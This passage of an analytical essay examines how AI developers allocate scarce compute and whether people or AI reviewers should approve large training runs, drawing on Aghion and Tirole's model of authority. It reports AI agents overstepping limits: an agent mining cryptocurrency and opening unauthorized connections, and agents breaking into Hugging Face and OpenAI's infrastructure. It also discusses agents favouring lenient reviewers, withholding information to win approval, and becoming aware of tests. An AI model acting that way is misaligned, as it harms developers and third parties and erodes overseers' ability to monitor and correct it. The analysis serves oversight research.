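A budget also works only if the developer knows where its compute goes. The team behind ROME ran into this problem during its research, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and they coincided with times when an AI agent was using tools and running code.

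The team concluded that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to training and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The paper calls the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning. The team responded by tightening restrictions and changing its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

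If this account is right, an ordinary scheduler would have shown the chips as busy with an approved job. The GPU-hours would have counted against the team's budget as training, and nobody reading the totals would have seen anything wrong. The account doesn't include the amount of compute the agent diverted.

What happened is disputed, however. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later statement that a commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. It adds that monitoring caught this immediately, and that everything happened in an isolated test environment with no effect outside it.

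The statement is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes repeated violations outside the intended environment and a real loss of training compute. Perhaps the statement covers only one of several episodes. Commenters also suggested that one of the models generating ROME's training data, rather than ROME itself, may have been responsible, because the paper describes the incident in its section on data. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the trigger for the mining is unclear and cautions against treating the mining as a conscious decision.

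The case is therefore poor evidence about why an agent might take compute, and no evidence about how often it happens. But in both versions, security monitoring found the activity without help from compute accounting. A developer with scarce chips has a good reason to reclaim them from a miner, but can do so only after detecting the mining.

### Preventing waste and preventing harm

Diverting chips to cryptocurrency mining is both wasteful and harmful, but many wasteful experiments hurt nobody, and some harmful jobs use almost no compute. A developer gains more from preventing waste when GPU-hours are more valuable, but its reasons for preventing harm don't depend on the price of chips.

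A job's purpose or size may reveal little about its danger, as a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows. OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test meant to measure their abilities, not to train a frontier model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute just to investigate, which is in the same range as the cost of the 5,000-chip run.

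Until then, OpenAI had focused its research monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. It did not monitor every training run or test that used tools. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to this test.

OpenAI's new rules depend on what a model can do and whether it has tools, with no exemption for small jobs. They require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. For Astra itself, they cover all use with tools. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish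 within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's decisions that summer about which runs to hold back also didn't track run size. On September 1, the company said its large run had resumed but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It gave no specific reason for the delays. A reviewer who cared only about wasted compute would have had much more reason to hold back the large run.

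Preventing harm also uses chips. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, so monitoring them at that rate would add $480 a day. If compute is worth three times its price to the developer, that monitoring displaces experiments worth $1,440 a day.

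A chip shortage therefore gives a company more reason to prevent waste, but it also increases what the company must give up to prevent harm. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, overseen by a board committee. These leaders also have to find the chips for OpenAI's research and products.

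## Would people or AI systems make the allocation decisions?

OpenAI's leaders and the managers who grant its teams extra chips are people, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain why. Scarcity is a reason to have the best available judge allocate chips, whether that is a person or an AI system.

### When delegating pays

Delegating the decision to an AI system pays if the compute it saves through better choices is worth more than the expected cost of errors that only people would catch. For a single run, the condition is

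λ·c·g + s > p·D

As in the review rule, c is the price of the run's compute and λ is the value of compute divided by its price. The variable g is the extra share of compute that an AI reviewer saves compared with a human reviewer, and s is the saving in reviewers' time and delay. The probability that the AI reviewer approves something disastrous that a person would have stopped is p, and D is the cost of that disaster. D includes harms such as a security breach but not wasted compute, which is already included in g.

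Suppose a fifth of large runs are wasteful, a human reviewer catches half of those, an AI reviewer catches 70 percent, and both stop equally few good runs. Then g is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. On the 5,000-chip run from the opening example, the AI reviewer saves about $270,000 more than the human reviewer, or about $800,000 more if λ is 3. The saving in reviewers' time is tiny by comparison, so the table omits it.

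| Cost of the disaster (D) | Delegating pays if p is below (λ = 1) | Delegating pays if p is below (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 37 | 1 in 12 |
| $100 million | 1 in 370 | 1 in 120 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1,200 |

Tripling the value of compute triples the risk that a developer should accept in return for better allocation decisions. Scarcity, the original reason for careful human review, therefore becomes a reason to end it if an AI reviewer makes better decisions. The effect reverses if the AI reviewer is worse than people. For example, an AI reviewer that caught only 30 percent of wasteful runs would have a g of −0.04, and scarcer compute would strengthen the case for keeping human reviewers.

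In the test described earlier, Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than professional testers did. For harms like these, an AI reviewer may prevent more damage than it lets through, and delegating would make sense even if g were zero. The case for human review is stronger where the harm is unfamiliar, or where the AI reviewer shares a flaw with the agents it checks.

A developer can also keep both the human and the AI reviewer. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 85 percent of wasteful runs. Although the person is the worse judge, adding her saves about $200,000 per run beyond what the AI reviewer saves alone, far more than a few days of her time costs. But she can also stop good runs. On the earlier assumption that stopping a good run loses a net amount equal to its compute, keeping her loses money overall if she stops more than about one in 27 of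 the good runs that the AI reviewer would have approved. As AI reviewers improve, developers therefore have reason to limit how often people overrule them well before they have reason to stop consulting people.

### How good is AI research taste?

At present g is probably negative for the choice of large experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the test mentioned earlier, in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and people who had written the original papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

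| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had no trouble with the engineering, which included debugging rented GPUs, running hundreds of experiments and using hundreds of GPU-hours. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

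The agents were bad at deciding which hypotheses deserved more work. The agent on the personas paper planned to spend 42 hours on open exploration and compare three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the test failed. They repeated this until only a weak idea remained. An agent that allocated a developer's compute this way would reject its best ideas because of poor experiments.

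The result is more mixed for an AI system that only reviews proposals. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. But it listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it. However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Such a reviewer would be useless for allocating compute because it would also stop every good run.

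Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the problems probably aren't specific to one model or its software. A bigger doubt is how much of a developer's research looks like this. Agents do much better when they have a known score to improve, and many large runs test whether a method lowers the loss at a larger scale. An AI system could become better than people at judging whether a method will scale, yet still be poor at choosing which questions to research.

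People don't judge research very reliably either, so the standard AI systems would have to match isn't high. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the two committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a fresh round of reviewing would have turned down around half of the papers that got in. A research director knows her own projects better than a conference reviewer knows a stranger's paper, but she also has to judge an experiment before its result is known.

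A developer could measure g more directly by hiding the results of past experiments and asking researchers and AI systems to predict them. Distinguishing a judge who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent, with reasonable confidence, takes about 350 predictions from each. A developer with thousands of small experiments could collect those in weeks, but a developer that devoted 100,000 chips entirely to 5,000-chip runs could finish only about 260 of them in a year. It would have to establish the AI's record on small experiments and trust that the skill carries over to large ones. Developers confirm new training methods at scale because they face the same uncertainty about whether small-scale results carry over.

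People inside the companies mostly think that human judgment is still better than AI's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers rate the agents below themselves at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, and still give people most of the credit for key ideas. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express reports that METR also sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The human advantage could be brief, and a safeguard that depends on it would end when the advantage does.

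### The right to decide and the power to decide

A developer's AI agents may end up making allocation decisions even if the developer never delegates them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors has formal authority to reject a chief executive's plan, but if it knows much less about the business than she does, it will usually approve what she recommends, which gives her real authority.

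In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what each is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. B is the superior's profit from her favorite project. Their interests overlap only partly, so she expects a share a of that profit from his favorite. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff before the cost of investigating is

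E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

With probability E, she knows enough to choose a project herself. Otherwise, if he has learned enough to recommend one, she approves it, because his favorite project is on average better for her than no project.

If she gives the subordinate the right to decide, the outcome changes only when both of them are informed, which happens with probability E·e. She then gets a·B instead of B. If the amount each of them investigates stays the same, the right to decide is therefore worth E·e·(1 − a)·B to her. The table shows this value as a share of B when the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time.

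| Chance that the superior is informed | Interests overlap closely (a = 0.9) | Interests overlap loosely (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 40.5% |

The right to approve large runs is worth very little to a director who knows little about them, and it is worth least when the agents want nearly the same things she does.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the director's gain from becoming informed is proportional to (1 − a·e)·B, so she investigates more when the stakes are high and less when the subordinate is capable and shares her goals. If a is 0.9 and agents improve until e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the factor in brackets falls from 0.55 to about 0.15. Even if scarcity tripled B at the same time, she would have less reason to investigate than before. Real authority could pass to the agents gradually, without any change of policy, because a sensible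 director stops studying proposals that nearly always turn out well.

In the model, the main reason to give up formal authority is that a subordinate works harder to find good projects if nobody can overrule him. This probably matters much less for AI agents, since a developer can instruct them to investigate even if it might not follow their advice. A related and more worrying result is that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's does better by withholding information that would help her judge for herself. An agent whose training rewarded it for getting proposals approved could learn to do something similar. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of agents hiding or misrepresenting results, though those agents weren't seeking approval for compute.

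### What a director would have to check

Suppose AI agents ask a research director for a 5,000-chip run to test a new training method. They give her a clear ten-page proposal with scaling curves from small runs, a cost estimate and a recommendation. If she checks only that the proposal is internally consistent, the agents have made the decision. To have real authority, she needs some information that didn't come through them.

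Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it and "soft" if it amounts to a suggestion. The claim "This method should help at scale" is soft. The logs of the small runs are harder evidence, and the evidence is harder still if a team that didn't write the proposal repeats the key comparison. At the earlier prices, a pair of runs at 10^22 FLOP costs $28,000, or 0.4 percent of the cost of the large run.

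Before approving a large run, a director should have someone check that the old method got as much tuning as the new one. In the personas experiment, the agent eventually gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A director who had approved a large run before that test would have spent the compute on a mistaken claim.

The list of rejected ideas matters as much as the proposal. If the agents considered a hundred ideas, she could pick five of the rejected ones at random and check whether the tests were good enough to justify rejecting them. She should also read every review, because the agents in the experiment consulted several AI reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

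The agents don't have all the information she needs. Other teams know best what they would do with the chips, and security staff know what the job could reach if it went wrong. She should also decide in advance which early results would make her stop the run, because she will have many chances to act on them over four weeks.

This work might take several people a few days, a small expense for a $6.7 million run. She can hand much of it to AI systems and still learn something the proposing agents didn't tell her, as long as those systems work separately and report to her. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, so a different model or a person who knows the subject would be a better check. If she can't judge every alternative, she can still refuse to sign until the agents supply verifiable evidence that rules out the worst ones.

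### Why people may keep the decision anyway

Companies often centralize decisions for reasons unrelated to who has the best judgment. Aghion and Tirole note that firms have traditionally centralized long-term investments and decisions that affect other divisions, and left purchasing and manufacturing to division managers. A large run resembles the centralized decisions because it takes chips from everyone else. Somebody also has to answer to the board and investors if $6.7 million of compute produces nothing, and an AI system can't lose its job or reputation over the loss.

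Large runs are also few enough for people to review. The maximum of 260 a year is five a week, which a small committee could review properly. Waiting does little harm if the review finishes before the developer reserves the chips. Two days of review add about 7 percent to the time a four-week run takes.

Security rules can require a person's approval regardless of the AI reviewer's record. Under the delegation condition, such a rule makes sense when D is very large and nobody can estimate p. For example, a developer might reasonably let an AI system rank experiments on a small model but require a person to approve any run that could give a frontier model new hacking abilities.

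Speed weakens some of these reasons. A delay matters more when a run is short, and even a large run can be short. The example run of 3.36 million GPU-hours would take about 34 hours on 100,000 chips if the work divided perfectly. A two-day review would then more than double the time from proposal to result. If agents could analyze each result and propose the next run within minutes, reviews would take up most of the schedule.

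Competition pushes developers to let AI systems approve large runs, though perhaps less than one might expect. In the example, human review leaves 10 percent of compute wasted and AI review leaves 6 percent. With the exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute that Tadepalli used, switching from human to AI review speeds up progress by about 2 percent, and switching to a perfect reviewer would speed it up by only about 5 percent, so keeping people in charge of approval wouldn't by itself put a developer far behind. Better ideas could speed up progress much more than better rejections, but a developer can let AI systems generate and rank the ideas while a person still approves the runs. Competition is therefore likely to give AI systems real authority long before it gives them formal authority.

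Developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing on common rules. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He later proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior. The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*).

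Such a limit would make a model's capabilities, rather than the number of chips a run uses, the trigger for a human decision. It would be hard to apply evenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that perplexity reflects only pretraining, and that scores vary with the training data and how each developer divides text into tokens. Not everyone supports slowing down, either. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a similar call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

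### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 show people using their formal authority over large runs. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training container service, which runs programs in separate compartments. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

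| Date | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | The container service, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Some work under stronger controls; until August 6, most Astra-class experiments, by GPU use, tested safety and security improvements |
| August 7 | Astra work outside higher-security environments | Work on other models, which took over most of the freed chips |
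| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run itself, after OpenAI met new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Some smaller experimental runs, still on hold | The largest run |

A desire to save compute can't explain OpenAI's decisions to shut down a working training service and delay the largest run. OpenAI gave security and safety as its reasons, and a shortage of chips made acting on them a greater sacrifice.

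Figures from OpenAI imply that, before the restrictions of August 7, Astra-class work used about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads the company analyzed. They also imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent in the week after the restrictions, because other models took up most of the freed chips. When researchers can move chips to other work this easily, leaders give up less by stopping a dangerous run, but stopping it also does less to slow research as a whole.

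According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show a large improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and November's GPT-6.2, and another in its next internal model. So the summer's pauses didn't prevent rapid progress. But those figures cover pretraining, so they don't establish whether every reinforcement learning run that OpenAI held back in September has resumed.

What happened in July was close to an arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without prior approval, and the superior reviews it afterwards and stops it if the harm is serious enough to justify interrupting. This protects people only if the superior finds out in time, and in July OpenAI's agents had already broken into its systems when people stopped the work. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of checking AI behavior to get worse as models become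 more aware that they are being tested. OpenAI's leaders could then keep the right to stop any run but lack the information they need to know when to use it.
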